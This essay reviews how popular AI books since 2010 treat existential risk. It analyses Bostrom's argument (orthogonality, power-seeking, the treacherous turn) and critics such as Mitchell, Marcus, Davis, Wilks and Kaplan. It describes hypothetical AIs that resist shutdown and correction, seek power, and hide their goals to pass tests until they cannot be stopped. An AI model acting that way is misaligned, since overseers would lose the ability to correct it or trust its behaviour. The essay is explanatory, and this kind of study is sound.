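# Popular histories of AI since 2010 and what they say about existential risk

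## The books, and the argument they judge

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what normally takes human intelligence, such as recognising a face, playing chess or holding a conversation. Many popular books about it have been published since about 2010. Some are histories, which follow the field from its founding in the 1950s to the machines in the news at the time of writing. Others are guides, which explain to readers without mathematical training how the machines work and where they fail. Computer scientists wrote many of these books, and science journalists wrote most of the rest.

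Near the end of their books, most of these authors ask whether advanced AI could destroy humanity or push it aside for good. This danger is usually called existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), uses the term only for extinction, since public debate is mostly about extinction. The choice of definition affects how one reads the books, because an author who doubts that machines would ever kill everyone but thinks they could end up in charge accepts an existential risk on the broad definition but not on the narrow one.

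The worry is much older than the books. The mathematicians Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good both expressed it decades ago, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research survey written for governments. In 1965, Good proposed that machines able to design better machines would set off runaway improvement, which he called an intelligence explosion. AI researchers were mostly unconvinced. Their American professional association convened a panel on the long-term future in 2009. *AI Risk Skepticism*, by the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021), quotes the panel's finding of "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion".

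### Which books

Nobody could read all the books on AI. WorldCat, a shared library catalogue, listed over 36,000 of them by December 2019, according to Kassan's *Ten Years Away*, a review for *Skeptic* magazine. That was three years before ChatGPT, and the number has surely grown since.

This report covers books published in 2010 or later that are written for readers with no training in AI, tell its history or explain how it works, and include some judgment on existential risk. It excludes textbooks, business manuals and novels. Most of the authors are computer scientists or science writers. The report also includes a few authors from other fields, above all the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, because so many of the others wrote in reply to them.

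The selection rule favours well-known books, mostly in English, and leaves out any author who never raised the question, perhaps because it seemed too silly to mention. The books are therefore not a statistical sample. Even if most of the chosen authors in some year thought the danger remote, most writers on AI may not have.

### The books beside the events

A judgment about AI is partly a reaction to the machines of its day, so the dates matter.

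- 2012: ImageNet was a yearly contest in which programs named the objects in photographs. A program from the University of Toronto failed on about 15 per cent of them, against about 26 per cent for the runner-up. It used deep learning, in which a many-layered network of simple computing units, loosely inspired by brain cells, adjusts its own connections until it picks up the patterns in a large body of data. Most of the field soon switched to the method. James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, published *Our Final Invention*, a popular book wholly about the danger, in 2013.
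- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in Britain in July and in the United States in September. It set the terms for nearly everything that followed.
- 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden published *AI: Its Nature and Future* that year. In 2017 came Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and *Le Mythe de la Singularité*, in which the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia attacked the singularity, a point at which technological change becomes too fast to foresee (the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast it for 2045). The autumn of 2019 brought *Rebooting AI* by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell and *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* by Melanie Mitchell.
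- 2020: The company OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a large language model (LLM), which is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write. Michael Wooldridge's history *The Road to Conscious Machines* had come out a few weeks earlier. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* followed in the autumn, and Erik Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* and Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* in 2021.
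- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which put an LLM in front of anyone with a web browser. Later books had a readership that had used the thing. They include *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, *AI Snake Oil* (2024) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

The three books of autumn 2019 are useful to compare because they appeared within about six weeks of one another. Russell warned of catastrophe, while Mitchell, like Marcus and Davis, thought machines were far too limited to cause one. All four are long-established computer scientists or cognitive scientists, and they were judging the same machines. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public statements about AI risk, traces such splits to people's different starting premises.

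### The argument in five steps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still calls such a system "hypothetical". Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. A chess computer does not qualify because it excels at only one task.

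Writers have laid out the case for existential risk in several ways, but the core of it is this:

1. People can build machines that far surpass them in general intelligence.
2. A machine's intelligence does not determine its goals.
3. Most goals give a capable machine reasons to survive, acquire resources and gain power.
4. Stating human goals correctly, so that a machine pursues what people actually want, is hard.
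5. Once a very capable machine has the wrong goals, people may be unable to correct it.

The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, which Bostrom (2003) sketched in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, a goal that high intelligence does not rule out. In Bostrom's telling, "a well-meaning team of programmers" made a mistake in designing its goal system. The machine would seek matter, energy and factories because they help it make paperclips, and it would resist any attempt to change its goal because a machine with a different goal would make fewer. Though it bears no one ill will, it would end up turning first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

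The paper is less gloomy than its reputation suggests. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence with good motives could cure diseases and protect humanity from other dangers, such as war with advanced nanotechnology. He concluded that the safest course was to build one, with great care, "as soon as possible". He used the paperclip example to show how much depends on getting the top goal right at the start.

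#### Superhuman machines

Events can test the claim that people can build such machines more directly than they can test the argument's other claims. In 2003 Bostrom asked readers only not to dismiss the possibility of superintelligence within the lifetime of people then alive. He also thought that machines might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in days. The argument does not strictly need that speed, though a slower arrival would leave more time to notice mistakes.

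In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, a 2019 newspaper essay adapted partly from her book, Mitchell put general machine intelligence "many decades, if not centuries" away. She argued that people underestimate how complicated human intelligence is, and that its supposed defects, such as emotion and bias, may be part of what makes it general. Opinion has since changed about how fast AI is progressing, though not about where it will lead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which involved over 100 experts, found that capabilities were improving faster than many experts had anticipated, and treated both a plateau and a dramatic acceleration by 2030 as plausible.

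#### Goals and intelligence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the second step the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an imaginary man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. We might call this man irrational, but he can still be excellent at planning.

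The thesis is weaker than many of its critics and some of its supporters suppose. It concerns which minds are possible, and does not imply that an intelligent machine will probably have bad goals. Bostrom notes exceptions even to the claim about possibility, since a mind that strongly wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. If the thesis is true, though, we cannot assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be wise and kind simply because it was intelligent.

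Mitchell denies that a machine's goals can be independent of its intelligence in this way. She thinks a generally intelligent machine would develop its goals along with its other abilities, by living in human society, and that common sense and social judgment would temper them. A machine smart enough to take over the world but without the sense to want anything except paperclips seems incoherent to her. But her claim only partly conflicts with Bostrom's, because hers is about the machines people are likely to build and his is about all the machines that could exist. She could be right about the likely machines without refuting his broader claim, and the likely machines are the ones that matter for the risk.

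#### Reasons to seek power

The third step is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate goals. The computer scientist Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gave the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play when it is off, so it has a reason to prevent people from turning it off, even if it doesn't fear death. Bostrom's list of intermediate goals includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Modest goals offer less protection than one would expect, because a machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then gather resources forever to keep checking that there really are 32.

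The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, turned this into a precise claim. He models ignorance about a machine's preferences by drawing them at random. Each possible outcome gets a score between 0 and 1, with no outcome favoured beforehand, and the machine acts to maximise its expected score. Roughly, an intermediate goal is convergent if a machine with such preferences would more likely than not pursue it. A simple example shows why power tends to meet this definition. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and a second door leads to a choice between two others. With random preferences, the highest-scoring of the three outcomes lies behind the second door two times in three, so the machine usually prefers that door, which keeps more options open.

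Tarsney concluded that the claim contains some truth, but also proved that no convergent goal ranks every set of options a machine might face. So in many situations, knowing that power is useful doesn't help predict what the machine will do. It helps more when the machine has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

Thorstad (2026) raises a different objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The argument needs to show that an agent will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a far stronger claim than that power would help the agent or that the agent will seek it. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his aims, but that does not mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This seems right as far as it goes. It also shifts the dispute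 to whether a machine has anything like those scruples, which depends on what its makers manage to put into it.

#### Stating what people want

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and the goals its makers intended. Swoboda and colleagues introduce it with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Russell's modern version is a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone tumours because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

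The makers of an AI system may reward the wrong thing, much as Midas wished for the wrong thing. Or they may reward the right thing and the system may still learn something else. As an example of the second problem, Thorstad describes a program that learned to open chests with keys but also learned to seek the keys themselves. In a new setting with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

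Thorstad doubts that such toy cases scale up. He gave Russell's example to GPT-4o, a 2024 language model that was no longer among the best, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is real evidence against the picture, common in older writing, of a machine that takes every instruction too literally. It is weaker evidence about a machine's goals, because a conversation shows what a model can recognise as wrong, and under the orthogonality thesis a machine could understand morality perfectly well without caring about it.

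#### Correcting a mistake

Engineers normally fix faults after finding them. Bostrom thought this might fail with AI because of the treacherous turn, which he described in a passage of his 2014 book reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. A weak machine with the wrong goals has good reason to behave well, since people would otherwise shut it down or alter it. So it passes its tests, and passes more of them as it gets smarter. Once it is too powerful for anyone to stop, it no longer cooperates. If this is possible, a long record of good behaviour is poor evidence of safety, because a machine waiting until it can't be stopped would have the same record as a safe one.

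For a long time this was reasoned about without experiments, but there are now some to draw on. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties that would help a system escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Their overall grade was "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the danger but comes largely from artificial set-ups that may not resemble real use. The grade is not a probability. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026.

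### Five kinds of verdict

The argument depends on every one of its five steps, so a reader who rejects any of them may reject the conclusion. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, made this his main complaint. In a remark that Yampolskiy quotes, he said the scenarios involve a long series of ifs, "a failure of which at any point would negate the apocalypse". His logic is sound, but it does not show that the argument is weak. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, given the steps before it, the conclusion has a 59 per cent chance. At 60 per cent a step, it has an 8 per cent chance. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made this calculation with his own estimates in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), using a version of the argument that also covers the incentives to build such machines, and got about 5 per cent by 2070. His low and high guesses for the premises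 gave results from roughly 1 to 40 per cent.

Rejecting a step of this argument also doesn't rule out other dangers from AI. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish misaligned machines from accidents and misuse. A small group could, for instance, use AI to design a pathogen even if the AI had no goals of its own.

Yampolskiy sorted the sceptics' objections into six groups, but he counts scepticism as an error to cure and compares it with the denial of climate change, so his headings are not neutral. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey, distinguish people who dismiss the danger from people who grant some danger and doubt its extent. The conclusions of the popular books need finer divisions than that. They fall into five kinds:

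- The risk is unfounded. The investor Marc Andreessen is a clear case from outside the books. As *Why They Disagree* reconstructs his reasoning, the claims are untestable, and they contradict themselves by imagining a machine able to destroy the world yet so limited that blind rule-following derails it. This amounts to rejecting the separation of goals from intelligence.
- The risk is distant. Mitchell wrote in her 2019 book that she did not believe superintelligence was "anywhere on the horizon", a line that Kassan quotes with approval. The doubt falls on the first step, or at least on its date.
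- The risk is less important than other harms. On this view the talk of extinction draws attention from damage that AI already does, such as biased decisions, lost privacy and misinformation. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru is a prominent holder. One can take this position without rejecting any of the five steps, since it concerns what deserves attention now.
- The risk is uncertain. Tarsney defends the step about power and still writes that he is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument, mainly because alignment may or may not turn out to be hard.
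- The risk is serious. Bostrom and Russell hold this view. It does not require thinking catastrophe likely: a 5 per cent chance of losing everything is enough for many people.

An author can hold more than one of these views at once. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that the extinction claim was "very unlikely and speculative" and that it took the focus away from more important things. If superhuman machines arrive early, the view that the danger is distant will be wrong, but someone who thinks that intelligence brings good judgment with it could still see no reason to worry.

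## How the books summarised Bostrom and the paperclip maximizer

Most people who know the paperclip maximizer probably met it in a paragraph or two of someone else's book, talk or article. These retellings vary a good deal, and several authors argued against a version that was easier to refute than the original. Dafoe and Russell (2016) defended Bostrom against the computer scientist Oren Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. In response, Etzioni still disputed the risk but agreed that the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied.

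### The retellings side by side

Ernest Davis, a sceptic who later wrote *Rebooting AI* with Gary Marcus, gave one of the closest summaries when he reviewed *Superintelligence* within months of its publication. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, explained that the machine could do harm without malice. It might only be trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then an unproved statement about prime numbers, and would gather resources across the galaxy for extra computing power. Davis also included Bostrom's point that asking for a fixed number of paperclips would not help.

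Marcus told a simpler story in a talk for the website Big Think. His machine makes paperclips harmlessly for a while, runs out of metal, and then turns to people because their bodies contain small amounts of it.

Mitchell summarised the argument at least twice. Her 2019 essay replaces the paperclips with an example of Russell's, a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by reducing the human population to zero. Her December 2022 column in Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, uses the paperclip example and states both the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence.

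Yorick Wilks, a British computer scientist who worked on language, published the popular book *Artificial Intelligence: Modern Magic or Dangerous Future?* in 2019. That May he gave a lecture at Gresham College in London, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), which was mostly about Bostrom. It covered far more of Bostrom's book than the other works did, and Wilks liked very little of the book. Jerry Kaplan, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who taught at Stanford, wrote two guides to AI for the same Oxford University Press series. Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is the transcript of a talk on the earlier guide, and the later guide is *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, 2024).

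*Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, a September 2014 press article on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, gives a friendlier version. Its machine starts by collecting paperclips, works out that it could get more if it were smarter, and starts improving itself.

| Summary | Steps kept | Steps dropped or altered |
|---|---|---|
| Davis, 2014 | Superhuman machines; harmless goals; gathering resources; difficulty of instilling morality | Drops the treacherous turn; makes the machine nearly omnipotent |
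| CSER, 2014 | Harmless goal; self-improvement as a means to it | Describes the machine as lacking common sense |
| Kaplan's Carnegie Council talk, 2016 | Superhuman machines | Drops the reasons to seek power; treats the argument as a forecast from current trends |
| Mitchell, 2019 | Superhuman machines, arriving quickly; a wrong goal is fatal | Drops the reasons to seek power and to resist correction |
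| Wilks, 2019 | Fixed goals; treacherous turn; difficulty of instilling values | Drops the reason goals stay fixed; makes the machine's values hostile |
| Marcus, undated | Harmless goal; people become raw material | Drops the reasons to seek power; makes the machine too stupid to understand anything else |
| Mitchell's Quanta Magazine column, 2022 | Both of Bostrom's theses; difficulty of stating what people want | Adds that superintelligence will come soon; has the machine wait for people to insert goals |
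| Kaplan, 2024 (introduction) | Superhuman machines | Has machines grow goals of their own and decide to kill people |

Russell's *Human Compatible* leaves out a lot without losing the argument. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Russell's usual example is Robbie, a robot butler who has to work out what his owner Harriet means when she asks him to shop or book an appointment. The book's index has no entry for "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single agent that no rival can challenge. Yet the reviewer thought Russell managed to explore some of the same extreme questions with this domestic example.

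### Paperclips without the pursuit of power

Instrumental convergence is the step that summaries omit most often. Another Quanta Magazine article introduces the paperclip story as a lesson in being careful what you wish for, with AI as the genie in the bottle and "make my home eco-friendly" as the wish that backfires. *Santa Fe Prof Dissects End-of-World Super-AI Claims*, Mind Matters' summary of Mitchell's 2022 column, shortens the story further, to an AI that "might use up the world's resources" in making paperclips. It omits both of Bostrom's theses, which Mitchell had included in her column.

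Without the missing step, this is a story about a badly worded order, and a sensible reader will wonder why nobody words the order better or switches the machine off when it has made too many paperclips. Bostrom answers with instrumental convergence and the treacherous turn. Both apply to nearly any goal, so giving the machine a goal other than making paperclips is no protection.

Whether an off switch looks like a good solution therefore depends on which version one has read. In his 2024 book, Kaplan recommends off switches and "proper circuit breakers", and says that building them "won't be hard to do". He does not mention in that passage that the machine might have reasons to interfere. Davis did consider a robot with some tendency towards self-preservation. He proposed a hidden device, which the robot could neither reach nor block, that would cut its power or set off a small grenade.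 This is a real answer to a machine that resists, but a poorer one to a machine that hides its intentions, since somebody has to see a reason to press the button.

### An illustration read as a forecast

LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a forum where Bostrom's argument has many supporters, explains the choice of paperclips. Nobody is likely to build such a machine, and paperclips carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The example therefore isolates the point that an innocuous-sounding goal can be deadly in a powerful enough machine. Marcus objected that machines could not even make paperclips unless people showed them every detail. That was a fair description of the machines he had in mind, but the thought experiment is not about them.

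Mitchell's 2022 column turns Bostrom's argument into a forecast. She wrote that he "made one final assumption", that researchers would *soon* create a superintelligence. He made no such assumption. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) quotes the preface of his book, where he writes that the argument does not depend on AI being "on the threshold of a big breakthrough", or on anyone's ability to date one. A good case for a long wait would therefore mainly affect how urgent the problem is, and would not defeat the argument.

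The critics have some excuse, though, because Bostrom does make a conditional forecast. Mitchell's 2019 essay quotes him calling existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence. Davis noticed that Bostrom gave neither a date nor a probability, but judged from the book's tone that he put the chance at at least one half. Undark understates Bostrom's case by resting it on the mere logical possibility of an intelligence explosion, since many logically possible disasters are not worth preparing for.

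Kaplan's treatment shows where reading the argument as a forecast can lead. He has said for years that runaway superintelligence is not a legitimate concern, but his reasons have changed. At the 2016 talk he first said that Stephen Hawking, who was well known for worrying about it, was not a computer scientist. Michael Kaufman, an audience member, pointed out that this was not an argument and asked for three or four reasons. Kaplan replied that programmers had used different tools to master chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, driving and Go, so these successes were not progress towards a general machine. He likened the pursuit of one to medieval attempts to turn lead into gold. Kaufman said he didn't think anyone was arguing that superintelligence was near, and asked about 80 or 100 years ahead. Kaplan said he could not tell what would happen in 100 or 200 years, but that it was still not something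 to worry about. He compared seeing current work as a step towards superintelligence to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the Moon.

By 2024 Kaplan no longer held the view on which that answer mostly rested. In his introduction he gives "a qualified yes" to the question of whether we have finally found artificial general intelligence, because the same language model can write a sonnet, explain how to change a tyre and plan a dinner. He nonetheless calls the existential worry "vastly overblown". He now argues that these systems have no minds and no independent goals, so there is no "they" to come for us.

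This replies to people who fear that machines will "somehow grow their own goals and desires". Some people do fear that, but Bostrom does not argue it. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already listed it as a misunderstanding, explaining that the concern was that a machine would wipe us out as a side effect of something else, not that it would "wake up" and want to. The confusion persists in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a recent sceptical essay, which describes the people it criticises as expecting machines to "reprogram themselves to adopt new, self-directed goals". Bostrom's machine would do almost the opposite, because it protects the goal it already has.

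### Did Mitchell garble the idea of inserted goals?

Readers sympathetic to Bostrom complained about a different part of Mitchell's 2022 column. She wrote that his conclusion follows if one believes, among other things, that humans could "insert" any goal into a superintelligent machine. Later she wrote that, in keeping with the orthogonality thesis, people imagine a machine that has become superintelligent without any goals of its own and is waiting for humans to supply them. *What does it mean to align AI with human values*, a forum discussion of the column, cites this second passage as an example of "weird misunderstandings", while granting that she had a decent grasp of the problem. The complaint is that much of the danger comes from nobody knowing how to insert a chosen goal.

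The complaint is right about the second passage. The orthogonality thesis is not the claim that a mind could become highly intelligent with no goals and acquire some later. The complaint is also right that the argument requires only that a machine could end up, by whatever route, with a goal its makers would regret, not that people could give it *any* goal.

Mitchell deserves more sympathy for using the word "insert". She took it from the other side. Her 2019 essay quotes Russell's warning that people will lose if they "insert the wrong objective" into a machine that surpasses them in intelligence. The paperclip story also begins with people giving a machine a goal, which it then pursues faithfully. Her column reports that many alignment researchers distrust inserted goals, and it explains their alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches how people behave and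 infers what they value. So she knew that these researchers wanted to avoid inserting goals, even though she listed it among their assumptions.

Her own view is that nobody could easily insert goals into a generally intelligent machine. This is closer to her opponents' view than either side seems to have noticed, because they conclude that we might get a machine whose goals we did not choose. She expects a machine's goals to develop through a social upbringing, as ours do, but this is reassuring only if the upbringing works.

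### Wilks's objections

Wilks thought *Superintelligence* resembled science fiction more than technical analysis. He thought its doom scenario drew on HAL 9000, the murderous spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL, too, was a single machine that was good at everything and had a fixed goal its crew did not know about. The resemblance is real, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

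His criticism of Bostrom's mathematics is better. Bostrom describes the growth of a machine's intelligence with the equation

dI/dt = O/R

where I is intelligence, O is the effort and skill going into improving it (Bostrom's "optimization power"), and R is "recalcitrance", or how hard further improvement is. If O grows because the machine helps to improve itself, and R does not grow as fast, progress accelerates. Wilks called this "decorative rather than quantitative mathematics", because O and R are not quantities anyone could calculate with. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a defence of Bostrom from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, largely concedes the point by noting that Bostrom offered his equations "for illustration only". Davis had a sharper version of the complaint. He thought that the expected leap from human to superhuman intelligence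 depended on treating intelligence as one measurable quantity, and became much less convincing without that simplification.

Wilks also asked why a superintelligence would keep its goals fixed. It could override anything its programmers had built in, so a fixed goal would have to be its own choice, and Bostrom "does not tell us" why it would choose that. Bostrom does give a reason, which is that a machine, like the paperclip maximizer, would judge any new goal by its present one. Likewise, a father who could take a pill to stop loving his children would refuse it, though nothing forces him to. Wilks added that fixed goals would be fatal to any living thing in a changing world, but a final goal can stay fixed while the plans for reaching it change.

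He made a stronger objection when he asked why there should be only one superintelligence. Several might exist, and they might cooperate. Bostrom's scenario of a single machine taking over does need an argument that there would be only one. A world of many machines might be easier to survive, but it might not be if none of them cared about people.

Wilks's last main objection was that Bostrom never explains where a machine's hostile values would come from. He observed that most religions worship a creator, so a machine might equally well revere humanity, even if it knew that its creators were less intelligent than itself. This reply to Bostrom fails for two reasons. First, the argument requires only values that leave people out, not hostile ones, and Wilks himself goes on to discuss what Bostrom calls the value-loading problem, the difficulty of getting human values into a machine. Second,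 the source of a machine's reverence for humanity would also need explaining.

Wilks thought superintelligence "highly unlikely to come about in the way Bostrom imagines", but he closed with a warning from the researcher Edward Geist that AI could threaten our survival without being smarter than us, by making the technologies behind older existential threats "faster, cheaper, and more deadly".

### "It would know what we meant"

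Another common objection is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely understand that nobody wanted the world turned into paperclips. Marcus argued that a machine able to chase people down for the metal in their bodies must have a lot of common sense. Davis argued that a machine could not be the master manipulator Bostrom describes unless it understood what people consider moral. Once it did, he found it hard to see "the technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality".

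Bostrom's supporters sometimes treat this as a beginner's mistake, but it is an easy one to make, because the thought experiment describes a mind that can outwit humanity yet follows a request for paperclips with idiotic literalness. The 2014 press article even reported Bostrom as saying that the danger was an agent that "lacks common sense". Both Wilks and Marcus were reminded of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. The comparison suits a stupid machine, but Marcus had once taken it more seriously. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes him writing in 2012 that almost any easy way of programming a computer to make people happy leads to "some variation or another on the Sorcerer's Apprentice".

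The standard reply is that one can understand an intention without being motivated by it. MIRI answered Davis that a person can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. Confidence tricksters, for example, understand what their victims want. On this reading, the paperclip machine knows that its makers would be horrified but treats their horror only as an obstacle. Davis's point about manipulation then becomes a reason for worry, because a machine that understands our morality will be better at pretending to share it.

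This answers the view that understanding is enough, but neither Davis nor Marcus quite held that view. Marcus wanted machines to have common sense, "some basic values" and a rule against harming humans. Davis suggested choosing a group of admirable dead people, whose biographies the machine would have read, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They had to be dead so that the machine could not manipulate their preferences. He offered this as a minimum that would prevent extermination and slavery, not as a complete ethics.

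The disagreement is then about how hard it is to make a machine act on what it understands, and whether its makers can do this in time. MIRI expected problems whenever the makers wrote Davis's rule. Before the machine was intelligent, they would have to define ideas such as "preference" in code, and would probably get them wrong. If they waited until it understood those ideas, they would have to trust a machine whose motives they had not yet secured. Marcus did not expect machines to become so resourceful before people had built in common sense and values.

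Large language models have made the first half of this trap less worrying. They learn a working grasp of human morality from text, without anyone defining its terms in code, and their makers then train them to act on it. The second half remains, because a model that has only learned what we like to hear can give the same answers as one that has absorbed our values.

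## The view that machines lack common sense, so the danger is distant

In 2019, machines still made mistakes about things a small child knows. Mitchell, and Marcus and Davis, focused on those mistakes in books published that year, and Larson did much the same in 2021. All four concluded that machines lacked common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that humans use without noticing. They thought that nobody would build a superintelligence without common sense, and that nobody was close to giving it to machines.

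Mitchell came to the subject through the fears of Douglas Hofstadter, her former doctoral supervisor, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In 2014 she went with him to a meeting at Google, where, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, he spoke of his dread that the company's ambitions would turn human beings into "relics". Kassan adds that Hofstadter was upset because one program had beaten the world chess champion and another had written a piece that people could not tell from real Chopin. Mitchell's book is a long answer to him, and its main message is that people overrate progress in AI.

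None of these authors holds that human-level machines are impossible. Marcus said in an interview that no physical law prevents us from building minds more powerful than our own. The interview was printed with The Economist's *Don’t trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, an extract from *Rebooting AI*. Larson calls human-level AI a "scientific unknown". Mitchell researches how to get machines to make analogies.

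### Right answers for the wrong reasons

By 2019 image-recognition programs did very well on standard tests, and the sceptics asked what those programs had learned. Henrik Warne, a programmer who summarised Mitchell's book, retells two of her examples. Researchers took a photograph of a school bus that a program had labelled correctly and altered its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The program then labelled it an ostrich. Researchers also made images that look like random noise to people, and programs identified these as particular objects with 99 per cent certainty. Computer scientists call such images adversarial examples. Anyone who knows what a bus is would not mistake one for an ostrich, so the programs must have learned something other than what a bus is.

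Mitchell describes a graduate student who trained a network to sort photographs by whether they contained an animal. It seemed to work, but the network was sorting them by whether the background was blurry. Nature photographers focus on the animal, so in the training photographs blurry backgrounds and animals went together. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) calls this shortcut learning. A network will pick up any statistical pattern that gives the right answers in training, and it goes wrong on pictures where the pattern does not hold.

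She told the story to show how little machines understood, but it also helps the people she was arguing against. The network passed its tests while learning something its maker did not want, and he found out only because he checked. This is a small, harmless example of how difficult it is to get a machine to pursue what people actually want, which is the fourth step in the argument for existential risk.

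Game-playing programs supplied another kind of evidence. AlphaGo played about five million games against itself and became good enough to beat Lee Sedol, but that skill didn't help it with any other game or anything outside games. Mitchell therefore remarked that "the lowest kindergartner in the school chess club is smarter than AlphaGo". DeepMind had used one method to train programs on *Breakout*, *Space Invaders* and *Pong*, but a program that had mastered one game could not carry its skill to the next. When DeepMind described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains", Marcus replied that charades is easy for people but far harder than Go for a machine, because it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

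### The bottle and the cup

The sceptics had a language test that two of them had helped to develop or study. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed it as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. They disliked the Turing test because it rewards deception, since a chatbot can get through five minutes by joking and changing the subject. In their test, the machine must answer a simple question directly, and no judge is needed to mark the answer.

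A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. The first sentence of the pair in Mitchell's book is "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full." The second replaces "full" with "empty". "It" refers to the cup in the first sentence and the bottle in the second. Hugging Face's *winograd wsc*, an online copy of the schema collection, credits the pair to Davis.

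Grammar does not show what "it" refers to, because the word could stand for either object in both sentences. Word order does not help either. A program that always picks the nearer noun will answer "the cup" both times, getting the first question right and the second wrong. Any rule that ignores the last word must give the same answer twice and so score exactly 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. Knowing which words tend to appear together is not much use, since people write about full bottles and empty cups as well as the reverse.

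A little physics settles the matter. Pouring moves water from the bottle to the cup, so the bottle empties as the cup fills. "Until" marks the moment the pouring stopped. It could have stopped because the cup was full or the bottle was empty, but not because the bottle was full. Hardly anyone would write this down, because every reader already knows it.

The designers knew that a careless pair could let a machine cheat. In one of their bad examples, a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. Racecars and speed go together in ordinary text, so a program could answer without understanding overtaking. They advised replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. They called a good schema "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge body of text would not help much. In the example that gave the test its name, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either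 feared or advocated violence. The designers thought it "wildly implausible" that a program could use statistics to work out which group was meant.

For some years machines did badly at working out what pronouns referred to. In a 2016 contest the best program scored 58 per cent, and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni joked that it was hard to believe a machine would take over the world when it couldn't work out what "it" referred to. New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a web page on the contest, reports that this score came from a first round of 60 pronoun problems and that nobody did well enough to reach the second. The best score Mitchell could report in her book was 61 per cent. She thought it "extremely unlikely" that machines would ever match people at translation or reading comprehension by learning only from online data, without real understanding.

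### What Marcus and Davis wanted to build in

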